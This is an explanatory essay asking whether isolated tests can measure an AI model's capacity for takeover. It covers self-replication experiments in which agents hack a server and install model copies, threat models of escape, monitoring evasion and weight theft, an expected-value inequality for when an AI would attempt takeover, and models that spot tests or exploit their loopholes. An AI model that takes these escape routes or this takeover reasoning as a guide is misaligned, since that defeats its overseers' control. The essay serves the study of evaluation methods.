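# Whether Tests of an AI Model in Isolation Can Measure Its Capacity for Takeover

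## Dangerous-capability tests and the takeover risk they stand in for

AI developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new AI models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons. Some of these tests address the worry that AI systems could escape human control and eventually take power. A prominent one checks whether a model can copy itself to other machines without human help. Testers mostly work in closed environments, but the danger would arise outside them, in a world that changes from year to year.

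In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of this kind in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The test used a private network to join two containers, which are sealed-off software environments that behave like separate computers. One held the AI, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers told the AI in a single prompt to break into the second machine, find the login details there and install a working copy of an AI model. Several models succeeded, and the best did so in most of its attempts.

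Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the study, told the Guardian that the world was fast approaching a point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told the same newspaper that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases", and that the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* includes both remarks. O'Reilly did not dispute the result, and thought it was probably the first of its kind. He and Ladish disagree about how well real networks would resist and who would notice. A company or regulator deciding whether the model needs stronger safeguards has to settle that disagreement too, and can't do so from the success rate alone.

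### Models, agents and the software around them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The file does nothing on its own. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "system" for a setup that combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. It defines an "agent" as an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The software that lets a model act this way is called its harness. The simplest harness gives the model a command line, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds back the results.

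In the Palisade test, "copying itself" meant different things for different models. The open-weight Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied their own weights and harness. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not do this, because outside testers can reach them only through the companies' servers, so Air and colleagues had them install a Qwen model instead. Those runs test whether an agent can carry out replication, but not whether it can steal its own weights, which a runaway Claude would have to do first.

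### From a task to a score to a duty

Evaluators start from a threat model, an account of how a harm could occur, and work back to the abilities it would require. One such threat is autonomous replication, in which an AI agent obtains computing resources and runs working copies of itself without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) split this ability into four parts in its RepliBench test suite: obtaining model weights, installing itself on new machines, acquiring the money or computing power to run there, and persisting by keeping its access and evading human attempts to regain control.

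Testers turn such abilities into tasks and place the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that often includes simulated versions of outside services. They then try to get its best performance, because a clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has. Air and colleagues wrote 22 variants of their prompt, presenting the same break-in as a hacking competition, for example, or as a safety evaluation. They tracked eight milestones, from finding the web application to starting a copy that answers requests, and measured success as the percentage of runs that reached the last one.

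A developer is obliged to act on a test score only if a safety framework or a government rule requires it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add protections, such as tighter security around the weights or limits on who may use the model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this remains voluntary, but the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI includes loss of control among four systemic risks that call for assessment (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

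The step from score to threshold is a judgment, and the wording matters more than it may seem. An early version of Anthropic's framework defined early signs of self-replication ability as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks. That gives a clear line. It also makes the score and the ability the same thing by decree, so that a model whose testers wrote poor prompts lacks the ability by definition. (Anthropic later dropped replication from that tier of thresholds altogether, as Air and colleagues recount.)

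### Whether a model can, and whether it would

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do if it tries (its capability), not what it tends to do (its propensity). In the Palisade test, the agent tried because the prompt told it to.

In that test, the largest Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. Of the 47 runs in which it went ahead, nine ended with a working copy. Air and colleagues report this as 19%, which leaves out the refusals; as a share of all runs it is about 7%. They are right to leave refusals out of a test of capability, because a refusal is evidence about willingness under one particular wording, and a change of wording or some further training can remove it. But neither figure measures how often the model would set out to spread unasked, and a headline that gives the 19% without its denominator encourages readers to think it does.

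### The list from 2023

Much of this testing draws on the list of dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper's lead author worked at Google DeepMind, and the co-authors included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper proposed two families of tests, one for dangerous capabilities and one for alignment, by which it meant whether the model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. It covered risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the political order, up to the disempowerment of governments and publics.

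"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation. Most are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Some would mainly help a misaligned system evade oversight.

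Self-proliferation is their broad term for something close to autonomous replication. A model with this ability might break out of its local environment, exploit gaps in the monitoring of its behavior, earn money through online piecework or ransomware, and use it to rent cloud computers and run many other AI systems on them. It is an odd item to list beside weapons or persuasion, because a copy harms nobody by existing. The case for including it is that defenders cannot contain a spreading agent in any single place and have to disable every copy, as Air and colleagues note. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, on the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gave a more open-ended reason in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They argued that systems able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles could have far-reaching consequences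 that are hard to foresee, and that measuring the ability could guide security and monitoring. There was also a practical side, since the same team had already run a self-proliferation test on GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, and Paul Christiano is an author of both papers.

Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Because the rule assumes the worst about the model's propensity to cause harm, a developer can act on a capability result without first establishing that propensity, which is much harder to test. But the rule leaves "suffice" undefined, and whether a model's capabilities suffice for a given harm depends on the defenses against it.

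The 2023 paper acknowledges this. The first limitation it lists is "factors beyond the AI system". For example, a model might use later models as tools, or civilization might turn out less resilient than expected. The paper sets aside structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, because model tests are less informative about them. It focuses on the model because one with dangerous enough abilities could pose a risk even in a seemingly harmless use. That is a good reason to test models, but it does not support the context-free reading, on which a test result means the same thing in every deployment and at every date. The paper does not defend that reading, which becomes tempting later, once a percentage from a sandbox test is written into a policy and the people applying the policy no longer look at how the test worked.

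### Takeover and what it depends on

AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. Regulators and scientific panels more often speak of loss of control, which is a broader term. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives two definitions of it. The EU's Code of Practice defines it as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication among the possible sources. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. A few unauthorized copies of a model on rented servers might meet the EU's definition without having taken over anything.

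Whether anything worse followed would depend partly on the model and partly on its surroundings, including where people deploy it and what they let it access. The same model can run in a chat window or in an agent that has the passwords to a company's servers. A system's affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Uuk and colleagues cite work by Stix and co-authors that focused on permissions, affordances and deployment context because the field understands so little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control.

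Society's reliance on AI matters in a different way. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, and reliance here also means letting those systems make decisions. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI systems until the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This can happen without any agent escaping confinement, so a replication test would not detect it. Uuk and colleagues also leave this passive route out of their assessment.

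Takeover risk also depends on the state of defenses. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported experiments suggesting that small models may be months away from being able to spread across poorly secured household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, replied in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices. The UK has already banned easily guessable default passwords on such products. If every country did the same and owners replaced their old boxes, fewer real devices would be open to a model, but its score on Anthropic's emulated network would not change. The number of open devices could also rise, if people plug in insecure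 devices faster than anyone patches them.

These tests raise two questions. The first is whether they capture takeover risk, or a usable part of it, when that risk depends on both the model and the world. The second is whether the same score on the same test should lead to the same obligations at different dates. Part of the answer depends on distinguishing what a system could do given any affordances from what it can do with the affordances it has now.

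### Why testers isolate the model at all

Although so much depends on a model's surroundings, evaluators have reasons to remove them, and the first is safety. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. Milder tests have also reached real people. In the evaluation of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Isolation sometimes fails, too. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 after discovering that Claude had internet access during some cyber evaluations, and it had to notify the outside parties affected.

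Sandboxes also make a test repeatable. Measuring a success rate takes many attempts from the same starting point. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, restoring the agent from a saved snapshot in most of them. Nobody could repeat a test this way on a live network, where the server's owner may repair the flaw after the first break-in.

Repeatability makes it possible to compare models. Air and colleagues put three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI through an identical procedure, so a higher score for a newer model suggests that the model is better. If they had attacked real servers in 2025 and different ones in 2026, they could not have told whether a higher score came from stronger attackers or weaker defenses. Deliberately keeping the test conditions fixed is a strength of the method, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how defenses have changed.

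Finally, developers need results before release, when there is no deployment to observe. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations even during training, early enough for developers to pause the training run. The deadline is even stricter for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

These reasons are good enough that isolated tests will stay in use, but their results are weak evidence of what happens outside the test. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies bearing on loss of control and found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds to expect the findings to hold in real deployment. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous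 abilities could go undetected before release.

Uuk and colleagues think the gap may lead people to underestimate the risk, while O'Reilly's remark about soft jelly suggests they may overestimate it. Both can be right, because the errors come from different omissions. A target without intrusion detection makes an agent look more dangerous than it would be on a well-monitored network. A sandbox where the agent has no money, or no stronger model to call on for help, makes it look less dangerous than it would be with those resources.

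## Whether takeover capability belongs to the model or to its situation

People who call a model "capable of takeover" may be describing its weights, which are the same wherever the model runs. Or they may mean what those weights could do from a particular starting point, with particular tools, in the world as it is that year. Anyone who uses a sandbox score as evidence about takeover has to choose between these meanings. Researchers who have tried to define the first keep finding that their definition depends on some fact about the world.

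### Three senses of "capable"

Apollo Research, a London group that evaluates AI systems, published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. The paper sorts the things a system could do into three sets.

Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical affordances, even ones it has no way of getting. A trained model in cold storage is absolutely capable of working as a chatbot, although it can't chat until someone runs it. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has only the absolute capability to browse, not the contextual one. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain. Sharkey and colleagues give the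 example of GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

B(M, a) stands for the set of behaviors that system M can exhibit with affordances a, and a₀ stands for the affordances M has now.

- Contextual capabilities: B(M, a₀).
- Reachable capabilities: the union of B(M, a) over every a that M could get to from a₀.
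- Absolute capabilities: the union of B(M, a) over every conceivable a.

Each set contains the one above it. If somebody gives the system a network connection, a₀ changes, so the system can do more now and can probably reach more situations later. Its absolute capabilities don't change, because they already include what it could do with a connection. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about how AI systems behave.

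A sandbox test measures what the system can do with the sandbox's affordances, including any it can gain during the test. In the Palisade test, for example, the agent had to gain access to the second machine, so the result measures reachable capability in an environment of two containers. A success also shows something about absolute capability, since a system that has done something once can do it with some set of affordances. A failure shows much less because, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, behavioral tests can show that a behavior is among a system's absolute capabilities but cannot conclusively show that it isn't. They hoped that interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside a network, would fill this gap, for instance by showing that a system has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but they described the field as in its infancy.

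Reachable capability in the outside world matters most for takeover, and neither success nor failure in an isolated test measures it. It depends on which servers have weak passwords, who answers the agent's messages and what its money can buy, and testers deliberately block those routes. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system that can interact with the world only through a terminal it uses to talk to researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities may be very large if it can manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access.

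That case also shows why it is risky to treat the model and its affordances as independent. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances orthogonal, but they add that highly capable systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out, so they are more likely to end up with affordances that nobody meant to give them. Among the most capable systems, capabilities and affordances may therefore increase together.

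Taken literally, the definition of absolute capabilities is too broad to separate models that are capable of takeover from models that are not. If "any hypothetical set of affordances" includes a world in which every army obeys whatever the system prints, then even a mediocre chatbot has the absolute capability to take over. A useful distinction has to consider only realistic affordances, and which affordances are realistic is a fact about the world.

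The system's boundary also creates a problem. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases as part of the system, so a developer who puts a hacking tool's manual into the system prompt may change the system's absolute capabilities. If the agent instead finds the same manual online, the added skill counts as reachable.

Sharkey and colleagues also count a system's extent of distribution (how many people it interacts with and how deeply others have built it into their own systems) as an affordance. By that definition, growing reliance on AI increases the contextual capabilities of deployed models even when their weights stay the same. They sensibly recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, which would cover a developer connecting a model to the internet. But much of the growth in reliance happens without anyone proposing it, as thousands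 of firms separately hand more tasks to AI.

### Safety as a property of the model

The context-free reading departs from traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, this context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this approach downstream safety. They contrast it with upstream safety, the typical focus of work on frontier AI, which covers matters beyond any specific application, such as whether a model can evade human control. A replication test belongs to upstream safety.

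The best-known objection to testing models in isolation comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only once a context is specified. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that urges the recipient to click a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

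Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist could use a model that never lies by having it summarize true stories, then adding a misleading frame. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

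They conclude that misuse should be stopped mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output, with defenses such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They recommend that assessors measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools, people and other models already make possible. With a larger group of researchers, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection and substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery. Those judgments covered the models and defenses of early 2024. Marginal risk depends on both, so it has to be reassessed when either changes.

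*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) also starts from the problem that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. It proposes supplying that missing context by showing risky answers only to verified users.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about a good deal but wrong to generalize. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system around it or on the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

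Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest, because they are answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether one can tell how safe a model is by looking at the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make things safer. Changing a model can make things safer even if its safety can't be judged in isolation, just as better brakes make a car safer on every road even though nobody can say how safe the car is without knowing the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they say that testing and aligning models is worthwhile. O'Keefe's reply therefore justifies work on models, but it does not show that a test result has a fixed meaning.

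### What changes when the AI is the one with the plan

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to many other failures. They did not list AI takeover among those failures, but it differs from misuse in a way that weakens one half of their argument and strengthens the other.

Their phishing example depends on a gap in knowledge, since the attacker knows what the email is for and the model doesn't. An AI that is trying to escape has no such gap. If it writes to a technician to obtain a password, it has the information about what the password is for. A model that never sought power in any setting would be safe against this threat wherever anyone ran it, and that would be a property of the model. So on propensity, takeover favors O'Keefe. (The gap can return if one AI farms out pieces of its plan to other models, each of which sees only a harmless-looking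 request. Verifying the human user would not help much either, because the agent's requests would arrive under a legitimate user's account.)

Sharkey and colleagues point out that testers can demonstrate a capability in a single setting, but would need to test all settings, or a representative sample of them, to demonstrate a propensity.

Context matters even more to capability here than in the misuse case, because the AI can look for a better context. An escaping agent may well search for a server with a weaker password, or ask its user for broader access. If it can move from one deployment to another, where it starts matters less than what it finds when it gets out, because it could gain much the same capabilities from many starting points.

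This argument supports only part of the context-free reading. If a model could escape from most deployments, its test result could mean roughly the same thing in all of them. But the argument doesn't show that the result would mean the same thing at every date, because an agent that escapes in 2030 will face different defenses and different rival AIs from one that escapes in 2026, even if both run on the same weights.

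### Attempts to define a takeover-capable AI

AI safety researchers have proposed competing definitions of "takeover-capable AI", each an attempt to turn a vague worry into a condition that a model either meets or doesn't.

One proposal counts an AI as takeover-capable if it would have a better than 25% chance of taking over, supposing it were motivated to try and no other actor had access to powerful AI. The assumption about other actors is presumably meant to separate the AI's own ability from the strength of its competitors. The definition also counts indirect routes. An AI would qualify if it escaped and built a stronger AI under its control that then took over, if it helped its developers seize power, or if it partnered with an adversary of the United States.

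A critic objected that the forecast depends mostly on the assumption that nobody else will have powerful AI. A leading AI company or a rival government that knew this could take its time, develop much stronger systems and gain a huge advantage over everyone. A better than 25% chance of takeover might then be a fair forecast even if its present system were nothing special, so existing models might already meet the definition. The researcher who proposed the assumption agreed that it was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about, but found the alternatives worse.

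AI defenses give a further reason to think the critic is right. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence about whether an AI company could overpower nations compares these defenses to police cars, which the police need in order to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws quickly, and auditors may come to need it to catch subtler fraud. The monopoly definition assumes that no other actor has powerful AI, so it also removes these defenses and leaves the attacker facing defenders with outdated tools.

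The critic proposed to compare possible futures instead. In one future, the leading AI projects immediately acquire security good enough to protect all their later models. In the other, thieves take the current weights first, and the projects then acquire equally good security. Theft of the current model is catastrophic if it makes AI-assisted takeover significantly more likely, for example at least twice as likely:

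P(takeover | theft, then good security) ≥ 2 × P(takeover | good security now)

Both futures include good later security because if thieves were going to steal next year's model anyway, stealing this year's would hardly matter, and the comparison would make every current model look harmless.

The critic paired this with a test for AI that seeks power outside human control. The test compares a future in which developers immediately become good at judging when a model is too risky to deploy with one in which they become equally good at it six months later. The critic chose judgment rather than skill at aligning models because assuming alignment skill would exclude the danger that people might have no competitive aligned AI and have to choose between deploying a misaligned one and being outcompeted.

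These comparisons are much closer to marginal risk than the monopoly definition is, and they are easier to connect to decisions about security and deployment. But a ratio gives odd results when the baseline risk is very low or very high. If theft raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would count as catastrophic. If the risk with good security were already 60%, no theft could double it, so the same model would not qualify even though the world would be far more dangerous. The factor of two was only an example, and using a fixed difference in probability would avoid this problem.

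A third researcher's or the first one's preferred wording would matter little here, since the remaining proposal stands on its own.

It counts an AI as takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known, human-controlled institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a plausible takeover. This could be because the AI can take over by itself, or because a human group could use it to take over almost at once and then resist any intervention. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI, meaning a set of AI agents running there without human knowledge or permission, would not meet this definition if outsiders could still defeat it by imposing much better security and controls on the company.

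It is hard to say what counts as prevention. If China were the only country able to build powerful AI, it could develop its own supply chains and put its data centers underground, and it is hard to think of an intervention that would stop it for good. The definition's defender accepted that delay should count as success. The definition was meant to identify the point at which aggressive intervention by many parties might already be too late.

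Each of these definitions depends partly on facts about the world outside the model, so whether a model meets one can change while its weights stay the same.

| Definition | Fact about the world in it | A change that could alter the verdict on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 25% chance under an AI monopoly | How well people could resist without powerful AI of their own | Countries remove critical systems from the internet |
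| Theft of the weights at least doubles the risk | What thieves could do with these weights that they can't do already | Another developer publishes an equally strong open-weight model |
| Six months' delay in good judgment at least doubles the risk | What developers would deploy in those six months | Competition pushes developers to deploy before they have finished testing |
| A few months of intervention would come too late | How fast and how forcefully institutions can act | Governments prepare and rehearse emergency shutdowns |

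### Why the world also affects whether an AI would try

An analysis of when takeover would be a rational choice for an AI suggests that the AI's wish to take over, like its chance of success, depends on the world as well as on the model.

One framework for AI power-seeking sorts the prerequisites into three groups: agency, goals, and incentives. The AI must make plans, act on them coherently, and consider plans that include takeover. Its goals must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and serve those goals. An assistant whose only goal is to deliver coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Finally, the AI's overall incentives must favor attempting a takeover.

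The incentives have five parts: how much the AI values the end state, how much it minds the steps on the way there, how bad a failed attempt would be for it, what its best alternative without takeover is, and how likely it is to succeed. If the AI reasons roughly in expected values, they fit into one inequality. Let p be the chance of success, S the value of a successful takeover after subtracting the AI's dislike of the means, F the value of a failed attempt, and N the value of the best peaceful alternative. The attempt is worthwhile when

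pS + (1 − p)F > N, that is, when p > (N − F) / (S − F),

provided that success is worth more to it than failure.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at S = 100, a failed one at F = −100 and not attempting one at N = 50. It then has reason to try only if its chance of success is above 75%, so at 60% it behaves well. If defenses deteriorate until its chance is 80%, the same AI with the same values has reason to try. N might also fall, say to −20, if the AI learns that its developer will soon replace it with a model that has different preferences. The threshold would then drop to 40%, and the AI would have reason to try at 60% even though the defenses had not changed.

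Classic arguments for AI risk mostly assume that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. The probability of success, p, is then close to 1, so the AI can largely ignore the possibility of failure, and if a rule stops it from using one method, it can choose another. If success is less likely and there are only a few possible routes, such as hacking data centers or lying to people, quite imprecise training against those acts might be enough. The number of routes depends partly on the world the AI is in.

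The framework allows for exceptions. Some AIs might refuse to break certain rules whatever the odds, so their behavior would depend less on p. Others might begin by seeking a little more freedom or a few more resources, with no thought of taking over. But if an AI does weigh its chances, good behavior in a sandbox where takeover is plainly impossible is poor evidence that it would behave well where takeover might be possible.

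### Vulnerability as a state of society

In a later Apollo Research playbook on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set aside a model's capabilities and propensities, which they call intrinsic factors, and concentrate on three extrinsic ones: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the use people put the system to and the environment it runs in. It may be high-stakes, as in the military, critical infrastructure or AI research itself. They define affordances as Sharkey and colleagues do. Permissions are the authorizations a system has to use its affordances. For example, an email account is an affordance, and the right to send messages without a person's approval is a permission.

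Stix and colleagues advise developers and deployers to ask whether a task needs a given affordance, and to grant the fewest permissions that will get the job done. They also warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions. This is the single-terminal problem again, and it limits how far anyone can manage the outside factors without knowing what the model can do.

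Their central concept is a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when advanced AI systems have, or could independently acquire, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something such as misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. The definition includes capabilities that systems don't yet have but could acquire. A society can enter the state by giving AI systems more permissions as well as by building better models.

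In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described an extreme case, which he called a "sudden robot coup". The United States builds a vast autonomous robot army to compete with China, China does the same, and the robots then seize power. Greenblatt said this would not require very superhuman capabilities. Because people would already have armed the AI, it might never need to copy itself to another machine, so its score on a replication test would be a poor measure of the danger.

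Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a state of vulnerability eventually unless it handles the economic and strategic pressures well, and that it would then very likely face a loss-of-control threat at some point. Their argument is theoretical. They don't estimate how likely particular scenarios are, or discuss how likely a given capability is to lead to one. Their scale of outcomes also doesn't correspond exactly to takeover. It runs from deviation, which people can contain fairly easily, through bounded loss of control, to strict loss of control, which covers maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, although a takeover could leave everyone alive but powerless.

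### Takeover on a progress bar

TakeOverBench, a website from the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, takes the opposite approach to Apollo's playbook. It uses benchmark scores to track "progress towards an AI takeover scenario". It draws its dangerous capabilities from the list by Shevlane and colleagues and connects them to four scenarios, in which AI takes over through weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, self-improvement, or collusion among AIs in powerful positions.

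The site links the collusion scenario to long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy, all of which are abilities of a model. But the scenario begins with AIs "at powerful positions". Somebody has to put them there, and no benchmark of the model could show whether anyone has. The weapons scenario likewise requires that AI gains access to weapons or control systems, which depends on how well people guard them.

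The site's creators warn that benchmark scores may not perfectly reflect the dangerous capability in question, and that experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are. They acknowledge that they had no scores for the latest models on many benchmarks, and that at launch nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year. They also consider the academic work on threat models very thin, and say that even good threat models would not show how much of each capability is too much.

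An early correction shows how much that last problem matters. One of the site's measures was the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The site first set its 100% mark at eight hours. Someone at METR objected that eight hours was not enough autonomy for takeover and suggested 40. They later described this figure as an initial guess at a warning threshold. Part of the reasoning was that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. The site adopted the 40-hour mark on January 29, 2026. This change alone lowered the score of a model with an eight-hour horizon from 100% to 20% on that measure.

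Better benchmarks and thresholds would fix most of the problems that the creators list, but the bars still wouldn't change when defenses do. The site could nonetheless be a rough guide over short periods. When models improve quickly and defenses change slowly, most of the monthly change in risk may come from the models, and a capability chart will then correctly show whether risk is rising or falling. This argument needs separate evidence that models are in fact improving quickly while defenses change slowly.

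### Two functions and the step between them

Let f(M, s) be the result of testing model M in setting s, including the harness, the prompts, the targets and the time allowed. Let the danger, g(M, w), be the probability of takeover if M exists in world w. The world includes where people deploy the model, what they let it access, how much they rely on it, what defenses they have and which other AIs are around.

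On the context-free reading, one can calculate g from f by a fixed rule. That can't be right in general, because w appears in g but not in f.

The notation also separates two reasons why the danger may change over time. Suppose M₁ and w₁ are this year's model and world, and M₂ and w₂ are next year's. Then

g(M₂, w₂) − g(M₁, w₁) = [g(M₂, w₁) − g(M₁, w₁)] + [g(M₂, w₂) − g(M₂, w₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the model while the world stays the same, and the second is the effect of the world changing around the new model. Testers who run both models in the same setting s learn something about the first bracket but nothing about the second.

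Inferring high danger from a high score requires showing that the real world offers openings like those in the test, and that the AI could complete the rest of the route to takeover, using either the tested ability or other means. To infer low danger from a low score, one has to show that the testers drew out the model's best performance, that the sandbox gave it at least as much to work with as the world would, and that every route to takeover requires the tested ability. Evidence for one set of claims may not support the other.

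## What replication tests in sandboxes found, and what they hold fixed

In 2023, researchers tested single steps of autonomous replication, and the best agents failed all but the easiest. By 2026, researchers were testing the whole process, and the best agents completed it in four out of five runs. In each test, the researchers decided beforehand what conditions the agent would face, such as who gave it a login and whether anyone was guarding the target, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions.

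### One step at a time

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues defined an agent as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it could make money, use the money to get computing power, install its own weights and software on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. They wrote 12 tasks that they expected to be easier than doing all of this, ranging from finding a password in a file system to phishing a consenting student for a university login. Three agents built on GPT-4 and one built on Claude each tried every task.

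The agents solved only the easiest tasks. On the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the targeted student, and used those details in the email. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild. They added that the result did not establish the limits of the underlying models, because fine-tuning or better software could turn the same model into a more capable agent.

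The testers gave the agents a lot of help. Agents often failed to open accounts with web services, so for most tasks the testers gave them working accounts, including access to Amazon's cloud. For the phishing task they also provided a debit card, and a human overseer intercepted the emails and played the student. When an agent refused a step, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go ahead. This help let the testers see how agents handled the later steps, but it also removed an obstacle that would have stopped many of them at the start.

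Google tried similar tasks on its first Gemini models and reported in *Gemini* (2023) that the agents were not close to succeeding at most of them. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a fuller account of such "self-proliferation" tasks in April 2024. Pan, Dai and colleagues compared these tasks with their own in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). DeepMind's agents had to start a machine on Google's cloud and install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, along with a simple web-browsing agent. This is a good test of system administration, but it doesn't test whether an agent can copy itself, because the model it installs is somebody else's.

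The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, covers more of the problem. The institute derived 20 families of tasks by adapting fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that breaks an event down into the conditions that produce it. It gives the number of tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. In one family, the agent signs up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In others, it must move model weights past security measures of varying strength, or set up copies that can in turn carry out the same task.

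The seven models that the institute tested were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as choosing a suitable cloud machine or sending cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch and to get past the more realistic protections around model weights. All of them failed the identity check, which required an agent to produce a fake ID and a matching selfie. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% "pass@10" on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when the institute used only the hardest variants.

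### What pass@10 measures

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one attempt in ten succeeds. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its single attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Setting this equal to 50% gives a p of about 6.7%, so an agent can reach the 50% mark on a task that it fails about 14 times out of 15. A family contains several tasks, so this conversion is only a rough guide to the RepliBench scores, but it shows that an agent may score above 50% and still fail most of its attempts.

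If a failed attempt sets off an alarm and someone shuts the agent down, the single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure. If nobody notices failures, the agent can try a hundred times, and even pass@10 understates how often it will eventually succeed. Which case applies depends on how closely people watch the systems under attack, and in a sandbox nobody is defending them.

### From start to finish

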